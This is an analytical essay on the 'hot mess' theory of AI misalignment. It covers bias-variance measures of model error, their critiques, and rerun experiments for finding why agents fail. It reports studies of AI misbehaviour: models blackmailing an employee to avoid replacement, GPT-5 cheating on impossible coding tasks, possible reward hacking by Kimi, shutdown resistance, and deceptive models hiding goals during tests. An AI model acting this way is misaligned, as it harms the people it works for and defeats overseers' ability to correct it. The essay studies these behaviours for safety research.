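*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume instead that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly. As evidence, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that people, the most intelligent animals, often sabotage their own plans. He also noted that when language models of the time misbehaved, there was almost never a clear rival goal behind it, and the behaviour depended on details such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed.

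To test this, five scientists ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The list mixed AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. People may also judge a crow less coherent than a sea anemone because they understand fewer of its reasons. And an entity with ten times another's raw ability would still be five times as effective if it wasted half of that ability on conflicting aims.

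### From inconsistent errors to industrial accidents

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the survey with measurements. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

Their argument starts from two premises. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal should reach the same bad outcome every time, so its errors will appear as bias, while an agent that pursues no consistent goal should go wrong differently each time, so its errors will appear as variance. The third premise, which comes from the experiments, is that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. The fourth is that people will give more capable systems longer tasks. If all this is right, the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody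 trained for. The team gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The conclusion is about the relative shares of bias and variance in a model's error, not the number of errors. A model could make far fewer errors than its predecessor even if variance accounted for a larger share of them.

### How the split works

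The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where the code either passes a test or fails it. If it passes in a fraction *p* of the runs, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, added up over all the questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

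Error-incoherence runs from 0, when every error repeats exactly, to 1, when none of the error is systematic. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.5, while an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 0. Like the measures of repeated success, error-incoherence distinguishes these two agents even though they have the same average success rate.

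For a single test, however, the ratio simplifies to *p*, the success rate. Code that passes in nine runs out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and code that passes in one run out of ten has 0.1.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln f(c)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\ln \bar f(c)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

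Here *f* is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the options in one attempt, and *c* is the correct option. The average $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the correct one 80% in one attempt and 20% in another. The rescaled geometric mean is 50% for each option. The error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is bias and 0.223 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.24.

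In classical statistics, variance measures how much predictions change when researchers retrain a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled it at least 30 times per question. On the two multiple-choice exams, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three random samples with each. The variance on those exams includes the model's sensitivity to its context, so it can't measure sampling randomness alone.

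### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their own attitudes to things like self-preservation. They also attempted the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, with each agent trying every task 30 times.

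Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, and the bugs by the number of actions. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. It rose at nearly the same rate in Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones gave more correct answers. The team calls the effect of length its most robust finding.

But longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To hold difficulty constant, the team split each question's samples at that question's median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence on GPQA and SWE-Bench, although average success was about the same in both halves.

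Bias has no clear meaning for open-ended questions about safety, because they have no fixed right answer. The team instead turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. The variation generally grew with the length of the reasoning. In one multiple-choice example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample, but the team picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

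### Larger models, an artificial optimiser and averaging

The results for model size are mixed. On the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the questions that needed the most, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

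A separate experiment tested whether models learn to aim at the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. The team generated 20,000 paths down a simple bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

whose lowest point is at *b*. An ordinary optimisation program produced the paths by moving a fixed distance downhill at each step. The team then trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to write the next step as a string of digits. In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

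This experiment ran at temperature zero, so its variance comes from the starting points and not from random sampling. If the starting points surround the bottom evenly and every path stops halfway, the average end point is the bottom, so the bias is zero. All the error is then variance and counts as inconsistency, even though every path falls short in the same way.

The team also tested whether averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces the variance. It collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same:

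$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

where *E* is the number of attempts in each average. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance makes up 75% of the error in a single attempt and 9% in an average of 32. An exam allows 32 attempts, but a migration agent can't average 32 deletions of the same live database. It would have to compare the proposed commands before running any of them.

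### Inability also produces bias

Many readers objected that the measurements don't support the argument. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can repeat an error because it can't do better. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment had a large bias, but this doesn't suggest that they had a goal other than reaching the minimum.

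There is plenty of evidence that models can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that read images to follow a path and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this, and a model gains nothing by giving one wrong sequence rather than another.

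Different models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, whereas random guessing would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting couldn't correct errors that most of the models shared, so a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

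In the discussion under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an author of the paper replied that the distinction between ability and propensity was unclear, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. This is true of behaviour, but in the argument, bias counts as a sign of a wrong goal, and a shared legal misconception is not a wrong goal.

If some of the bias comes from inability, wrong goals account for even less of the total error than the bias suggests, which would support the view that failures are accidents. But the objection weakens extrapolation to more capable systems, because bias that falls as networks grow may show only that they are becoming more able. In that case, we could infer little from the fall about whether a very capable system would have the right goal.

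### What the word "incoherence" suggests

The first version of the paper measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance and called it simply "incoherence", a word that ordinarily suggests confused thinking or conflicting aims. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* notes that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent by this measure. The measure also doesn't show how much error there is. With a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001, variance makes up 99.9% of the error, yet the model is almost always right and may be very good at pursuing goals.

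The authors largely conceded the point about the word. In a reply, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied, and distinguished it from making few errors and from making errors that fit together within one run, both of which people also call coherence. The same author accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper and the accompanying blog post now use "error-incoherence".

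Consistency within a single run matters for a long-running agent. An agent could spend 300 steps competently pursuing one wrong aim in the first run and a different one in the second. Its errors would vary between runs, but each run by itself would seem to follow a deliberate plan.

The authors still defended the substance of their claim, replying that variance is good news even when it makes up 99.9% of the error, because any unintended goal would then differ between copies of the model and over time. This would make it harder for many copies to work towards the same bad end, though a single run might still do serious damage.

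They also defended their description of the results for model size. The critic had objected that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments, including for four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3 on one of the exams. The authors replied that it clearly rose in two of their three settings. Those were the survey of opinions and the optimiser experiment, neither of which measures errors by large language models, so the paper's case that larger language models fail less consistently is weak.

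### Whether length itself is the cause

The effect of length needs a separate explanation, which could be the structure of the questions. Suppose a short chain of reasoning can make only one wrong option look plausible, while a longer chain can do this for three. Wrong answers will then vary more among long attempts than among short ones, whichever model is used. Splitting the samples at the median length doesn't rule this out, because both halves can contain the same number of right answers while the wrong answers vary more in the longer half.

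Another result in the paper suggests that length isn't the direct cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made answers less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. The long attempts in the median comparison may instead be the ones where the model was already confused. But a larger budget could also change how a model reasons, for example by giving it room to correct mistakes, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

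The paper's team claims only that length and error-incoherence rise together, and acknowledges that it did not study the mechanism. The mechanism may not matter much for predicting what failures will look like. If long tasks generally leave room for more kinds of mistake, failures on them will vary, whether the cause lies in the task or in the model. But someone who wants to repair an agent needs to know the mechanism, because shortening the agent's reasoning won't help if the task allows many different mistakes.

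A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that harder tasks produce more ordinary mistakes, and that there is no reason to expect wrong goals to become more common at the same rate. Variance should therefore make up a larger share of the error on harder tasks, even if wrong goals are no less common.

### Tasks with little room for a wrong goal

An exam question has one right answer, and a model gains little by aiming at anything else. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this problem by dividing bias into two parts:

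$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Bias has two parts. The first is the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. The team believes its tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind. It worries that when the training objective is badly specified, this second gap would come to account for most of the error, because the other sources shrink as models improve while the misspecification remains.

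The results therefore can't show that reward hacking is rare. If a reward favours finished migrations over intact records, a more capable agent should earn it more reliably and lose records more consistently. Hägele and colleagues also conclude in their revised blog post that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. People who cite the paper as evidence against misalignment in general have overlooked this.

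The critic adds that the argument can't account for a deceptive model, one that hides a wrong goal during testing. An author replied that it can, because such a model would consistently reach an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal. During testing, though, it would try to give the right answers, and its remaining errors would look like ordinary mistakes. Low measured bias on a test is therefore poor evidence of what the model would do later.

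### Eight right answers and one wrong

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues re-analysed the paper's raw data and found a problem in the multiple-choice measure itself. In the standard version of the exams, which the model-size results rely on, each sample is a single letter. The model effectively gives that option a probability of one and the others zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the analysis replaces zero with one part in a trillion, whose logarithm is −27.6. Let *g* be the share of samples that give the correct answer and *m* the share that give the model's most common answer. The formulas then simplify to

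$$\text{error} \approx 27.6\,(1-g) \qquad \text{bias}^2 \approx 27.6\,(m-g) \qquad \text{variance} \approx 27.6\,(1-m)$$

and the error-incoherence of one question is roughly (1 − *m*)/(1 − *g*).

Suppose a model answers a question nine times and is right eight times. The correct answer is also the most common one, so *m* and *g* are both 8/9. The bias is zero and the error-incoherence is 1. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, *m* is 8/9 and *g* is 1/9, so the error-incoherence is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125. The two scores are near opposite ends of the scale, even though the model gives its most common answer eight times out of nine in both cases.

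Graham and colleagues scored four invented sets of nine answers with the paper's own code:

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong option and two for another | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the three options | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that guesses evenly among the options scores lower than one that is nearly always right, because the samples are averaged with a geometric mean. When one option has eight samples and another has one, this mean gives the first about two billion times the weight of the second, so the "average" answer is almost exactly the most common one.

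Under Hägele and colleagues' definition, a model that gets eight answers out of nine right scores 1, because the measure concerns only errors and the model's only error was a departure from what it usually does. The score is easy to misread as a measure of how erratic the model is.

The same feature distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five of ten questions and answers the other five correctly 80% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 10% of samples and is wrong in 60%, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. Suppose a larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and answers the other nine correctly 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 9% of samples and is wrong in 19%, so its error-incoherence is 9/19, or 0.47. The larger model's score is nearly three times as high, even though its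 answers are slightly more consistent.

Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two samples disagree, the share of samples that differ from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They also fell on GPQA.

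In one comparison, agents showed a similar pattern. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 programming tasks. Claude behaved most consistently, GPT-5 came second and Llama came last. Success rates on a subset of ten tasks followed the same order, at 58% for Claude, 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama.

The four alternative measures, however, show how often a model's answers vary, whereas error-incoherence shows what share of its error comes from variance. Both kinds of measure can be useful. The alternative measures also partly reflect ability, since the answers of a model that is nearly always right can't vary much.

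The re-analysis also does not explain away the effect of length. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, and more questions with a fixed wrong answer would have lowered error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose instead, so something does make errors less consistent on the questions with longer reasoning.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Variance can also come from an ambiguous request, as it probably did in some of the tests of shutdown resistance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents became more reliable when researchers clarified their tasks, but they still followed different plans in different runs.

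Indifference causes variance when a model is forced to choose an option. In an earlier experiment that Graham and colleagues cite, researchers made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and a model picked a given country with a certain probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Some of the apparent preferences may therefore have been arbitrary picks, influenced by associations with the country names. Claude Sonnet 4 may have switched its answers to the question about disconnection for a similar reason.

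Graham and colleagues wrote the clear questions to exclude both causes. A model could also decline to answer or express doubt, and doing so every time counted as consistent. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position in all 20 samples on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, so even the most consistent model gave incompatible answers on about one question in seventeen.

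Narrow finetunes, models that researchers had trained further on one kind of behaviour, did much worse. The one trained on insecure code averaged the equivalent of 2.4 incompatible positions per question, compared with 1.06 for the ordinary models. Another, trained on facts that together matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It seems to have learned to mention Hitler rather than to take on his persona.

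So training towards bad behaviour can produce scattered errors as well as consistent ones. Some of the scatter may come from lost ability. The model trained on insecure code got 78% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 94% for the original. But the Hitler model lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted itself. In a small trial, mixing ordinary examples into the training data for two other finetunes restored their consistency.

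The test is deliberately lenient, so a good score doesn't show that a model is coherent. Graham and colleagues chose the questions, and the ones that seem clear-cut to them may be the ones companies train their models to answer consistently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that variance always means incoherence.

### Why consistency doesn't identify a cause

One defender of the hot mess paper argued on LessWrong that a capable agent with a wrong goal wouldn't act at random, because it would know the best way to achieve the goal and take it. If so, high variance would be evidence that an agent isn't capably pursuing a wrong goal. Another commenter answered that acting at random is often the best strategy. A poker player who always bluffs with the same hands soon loses, and an agent that always hides a forbidden change in the same file is easy for an inspector to catch.

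The result also depends on how the researcher records the outcome. Suppose a migration agent deletes one of two customer tables at random in every run. A researcher who checks each table separately will find each one intact half the time, giving an error-incoherence of 0.5. A researcher who only checks whether all customer records are intact will record "no" every time, giving 0. GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks raises the same problem, because it used various methods for the same purpose.

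All four combinations of consistency and purpose occur:

| | Errors repeat between runs | Errors vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by a goal | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | An agent exploits a shortcut in some runs of a machine-learning task and works honestly in others |
| Not driven by a goal | An image model reports the same wrong sequence of colours, as in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* | A migration agent deletes the records on an unlucky draw with a chance of one in 200 |

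The lower left cell also includes failures of attention, which can recur at the same step when the temperature is zero. The upper right cell may include an agent whose wrong goal is only slightly stronger than its tendency to obey, so small differences in context determine which one prevails.

If the company repeats its migration 30 times and loses the records every time, another retry is very unlikely to help. The cause could still be the agent's preference for finishing, an instruction lost in the context, or missing information about how the address table is linked to the customers. If the company loses the records in only 12 of the 30 runs, all of those causes remain possible, and so does bad luck in sampling.

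## Experiments that could separate the causes

Suppose the company has lost customer records in 12 of 30 migrations and wants to know why. It can vary one suspected cause at a time, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure rate changes.

The company should first make sure that the agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the scoring program and the environment first, since a faulty row count could make an intact database appear to have lost customers. The company also needs to be able to restore the state from just before the failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating misbehaving models, recommends saving at least the message history and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, which the company can't reset to an earlier state.

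### What each cause predicts

The table gives the predicted frequency of the deletion when the company reruns the agent from a saved point shortly before the deletion. "Common" means about as frequent as in reruns with nothing changed.

| Intervention | Unlucky draw | Limited attention | Bad examples in the history | Wrong goal from training | Ambiguous instruction | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
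| Resample from the step before the failure | Rare | Common | Common | Common, perhaps by another method | Common | Common |
| Replay that step at temperature zero | Never | Every time or never | Every time or never | Every time or never | Every time or never | Every time or never |
| Replace the history with an error-free one of equal length | Rare | Common | Falls | Common | Common | Common |
| Shorten the context but keep the instruction | Rare | Falls | Falls if the bad examples go too | Common | Common | Common |
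| Restate the instruction, with neutral text of equal length as a control | Rare | Falls | May fall | Common | Common | Common |
| Clarify the instruction | Rare | May fall | May fall | Common | Falls | Common |
| Change what is rewarded | Rare | Common | Common | Falls | Common | Common |
| Supply the plan or a tool | Rare | May fall | May fall | Common | May fall | Falls |

If the deletion was an unlucky draw, an unchanged rerun nearly always succeeds, so the other interventions can barely lower the failure rate. To identify the other causes, the company has to compare several rows. For example, clarifying the instruction may help both an agent with limited attention and one that misunderstood, but of the two, shortening the context should help only the agent with limited attention.

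A short test of whether a model follows its system prompt can't replace these reruns. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user message right after it. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it drifted in several of the long trading simulations.

### Why each test is imperfect

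The result of resampling depends on where the rerun starts. If the agent wrote at step 336 that the old address table could be deleted, reruns from step 340 will nearly always repeat the deletion, even if the remark at step 336 was itself an unlikely sample. The company should therefore resample many times from each of several earlier points and look for where the failure rate jumps. If a failure has a one in 50 chance of occurring, there is a 67% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 reruns, and it takes about 150 reruns without a failure to rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence.

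Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, but it also changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. In the three-token example, temperature zero rules out SKIP as well as DELETE. Over a whole migration, the agent would take a different route and might never reach the address table. The company can avoid this by keeping the first 339 steps and using temperature zero only for the next command. But if the deletion then doesn't happen, this shows only that it wasn't the most likely choice, which could be true whether its chance was one in 200 or 40%.

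An error-free history contains text that the agent didn't write, and the agent may react to how unnatural it looks. Shortening the context can also remove old mistakes and misleading look-alikes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, the company can replace the removed text with filler of the same length. If the deletion still becomes rarer, the content of the old text was the problem.

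A reminder signals to the agent that someone cares about the rule. Serval's neutral text controlled for the length of a reminder but not for this signal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve an older model's mathematics. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that Kimi showed poor judgement and was not reward hacking. However, a model that knew it was cheating might also have stopped once the question suggested that someone was watching. A better control for the migration would be an equally emphatic reminder of an unrelated rule, such as "Remember to log every command."

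A clarification that comes late in the context also serves as a reminder. The company can reduce this problem by editing the original sentence in place.

Changing the agent's reward also changes its task. If the company announces that it will score the agent on intact records, the agent has to count records as well as move them. The announcement also repeats the instruction. Højmark and colleagues avoided this repetition by putting the information into training documents, but few customers can do that. A customer could instead compare the announcement with one of equal length that rewards something irrelevant, such as a tidy log.

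A supplied plan can likewise contain a reminder, and an agent may ignore a tool that would have helped.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B each delete customer records in 40% of their runs, and both have an error-incoherence of 0.6. The company tests both agents under four conditions, or arms. In the changed-reward arm, it tests a version of each agent that was penalised more heavily during training for breaking instructions.

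| Arm | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 40% |
| Reminder | 15% | 40% |
| Changed reward | 40% | 15% |
| Both | 5% | 15% |

The reminder reduces A's failure rate by 25 percentage points, while the changed reward alone has no effect. For B, the changed reward reduces the failure rate, and the reminder doesn't help, either alone or when added to the changed reward. Limited attention is therefore the better explanation for A's failures, and a wrong goal is the better explanation for B's.

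A's combined arm is more surprising. The changed reward makes no difference by itself, but adding it to the reminder cuts failures from 15% to 5%. One possible reason is that without the reminder, A usually doesn't use the instruction, so a stronger preference for obeying it has no effect. With the reminder, A does use the instruction but sometimes overrides it to finish, and the new training corrects that.

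This makes it impossible to say what percentage of A's failures came from each cause. If the company fixes attention first, the reminder removes 25 points and the new reward another 10, so attention gets 71% of the blame and the goal 29%. If it fixes the reward first, that removes nothing and the reminder then removes 35 points, so attention gets 100%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the causes interact, and the size of the interaction is

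$$I = (f_{\text{reminder}} - f_{\text{both}}) - (f_{\text{unchanged}} - f_{\text{reward}})$$

where each *f* is a failure rate. For A this is (15 − 5) − (40 − 40), or 10 points. When it is zero, the order of removal doesn't matter.

One way to get a single figure for each cause is to average its effect over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. *ReplayRCA* mentions a method that uses this value to share credit among the steps of a run. For A, the Shapley value is 30 points for attention and 5 for the goal. But these averages don't predict the effect of making only one repair. A company that can afford only one would gain 25 points from the reminder or nothing from the new reward.

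Whether causes interact can also depend on whether the effect of a repair is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose each repair alone cuts a failure rate of 40% to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%. In percentage points the causes interact, because the second repair removes 20 points alone but only 10 after the first. As a ratio they don't, because the second repair halves the rate in both cases.

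Interactions also occur in real experiments. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose internal documents revealed that its main client was a government agency in Myanmar that spied on an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers changed the client's country to Sweden, the rate fell only to 59%, which could be chance, so testing one factor at a time would have suggested that the country didn't matter. But after they removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

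Faults in agents' runs may interact too. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around agents, reports an experiment that injected faults into 297 successful runs. One fault made the run fail 35.7% of the time, and two together did so 81.0% of the time. If two such faults acted independently, the figure would be about 59%. The faults may have made each other worse, but the pairs may also have included more of the harmful faults. Failure rates for the different faults ranged from 0.4% for truncating the context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop.

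### How many runs the company needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. A fall from 40% to 15% takes about 50 runs per arm, and a fall from 15% to 5% about 140. To detect the 10-point interaction in agent A, the company would need about 500 runs in each of the four arms, because the errors of all four estimates add up.

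Showing that an intervention has no effect also takes many runs. With 50 runs per arm and a failure rate of 40% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 19 percentage points either way. Changing the reward could therefore have a substantial effect even if the measured failure rate stays the same. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way takes about 185 runs per arm.

The company can save money by starting the reruns from step 300 instead of the beginning. However, the results of 500 reruns from one saved point apply only to that point. To draw a conclusion about migrations in general, the company should spread the runs over many migrations and compare the arms within each one.

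Researchers at AISI have run a much larger experiment of this type. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They used 23 models, 11 settings and more than 600,000 samples, and varied 12 factors independently of each other. Each sample therefore helped to estimate all 12 effects. Their formula was

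$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1 + \dots + c_{12})}}$$

where *b* sets the base rate and each *c* is the effect of one factor. Six factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the AI's goal and its users' goals. The other six included the wording of instructions and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained behaviour about equally well.

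If the models had misbehaved purely in pursuit of a goal, the strategic factors should have explained much more than the others. But Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the factors by judgement. The formula also has no term for interactions between factors. It adds their effects and converts the sum to a probability, so it could misdescribe an agent like A.

The same researchers warn against circular analysis. Their early tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they adjusted the settings until some appeared. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat was irrelevant, because the researcher chose a version in which the rate happened to be high. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random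 combinations of factors. A company that investigates only its worst migration would have the same problem.

### Resampling inside a model's reasoning

A rerun can also start in the middle of a model's written reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. They then generated 100 continuations from each sentence. To see how much a sentence *S* mattered, they compared the final answers *A* that followed it with the answers *A′* that followed when the model wrote a sentence *T* with a different meaning in its place:

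$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

For example, suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time after the original sentence and 40% after a replacement, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.38. If the replacement makes no difference, the importance is zero.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered most. Calculations mattered less, although they had seemed the most important in an older test that interrupts the model and forces it to answer. A calculation can change the forced answer even if the model was almost certain to make that calculation once it had chosen its plan. The command at step 340 may also have been almost certain once the plan was chosen.

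A model may also restate an idea after a researcher has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Eliminating sentences about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts and barely changed how often the models blackmailed anyone. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the behaviour.

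Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A hint can therefore influence many sentences without appearing in any of them, and a drive for self-preservation might do the same. Removing the threat from the scenario would test this more directly.

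Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if an experiment replaces part of an agent's history with handwritten text and finds no effect, the model may have disregarded the text because it was unlike its own. Sinha and colleagues did find a clear effect when they rewrote histories.

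Researchers have extended resampling to agents' actions. *Bridge Evidence* replays a search agent after deleting one document from its results, so any systematic change in its behaviour must come from that document. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at turn 3 and then fixed a bug. In an alternative run from the same point, the agent read the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish a cause. If both choices lead to success half the time, a quarter of all pairs will show a success after the original choice and a failure after the alternative.

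### Finding the decisive step

Because reruns are expensive, many researchers test whether a judge, usually another model, can find the decisive step from the transcript alone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. The best-known test is Who&When (2025), which *CatchBench* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs with human-verified labels. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the original Who&When study tried three methods, which were showing the judge the whole run, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly narrow the search by half. *ReplayRCA* describes the reported accuracy at identifying the step as low.

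The labels are part of the difficulty, because a run can contain many errors and deciding which one was decisive takes judgement. In TRAIL, another collection that *CatchBench* lists, people found 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run. Judges can also score well without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections.

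Researchers can get reliable labels by creating the failures themselves. Each of the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro began as a successful run, according to *ReCast* (2026). Researchers injected one error and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the injected error is known to have caused the failure. But injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier, which read one turn at a time, tied with GPT-4.1 on a collection containing both kinds. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on injected errors and worse on natural failures, so their ranking depended on the mix of the two. *VERSE* reports that even with injected faults, reading a transcript reveals the kind of fault much more reliably than its location.

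*ReplayRCA* scores diagnoses without labels. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. As a control, the software also repeats the agent's own action at the same step and lets it continue five times. The score is

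$$\text{causal repair} = s_{\text{replacement}} - s_{\text{original}}$$

where each *s* is the share of continuations that succeed. The control is essential, because replays from a random step with the agent's own action succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without it, a diagnosing model would get credit for the agent's better luck on a second try.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures, and their average repairs ranged from 32 to 51 percentage points. No two models had a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with other models predicted success poorly. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but ranked eighth in repairs.

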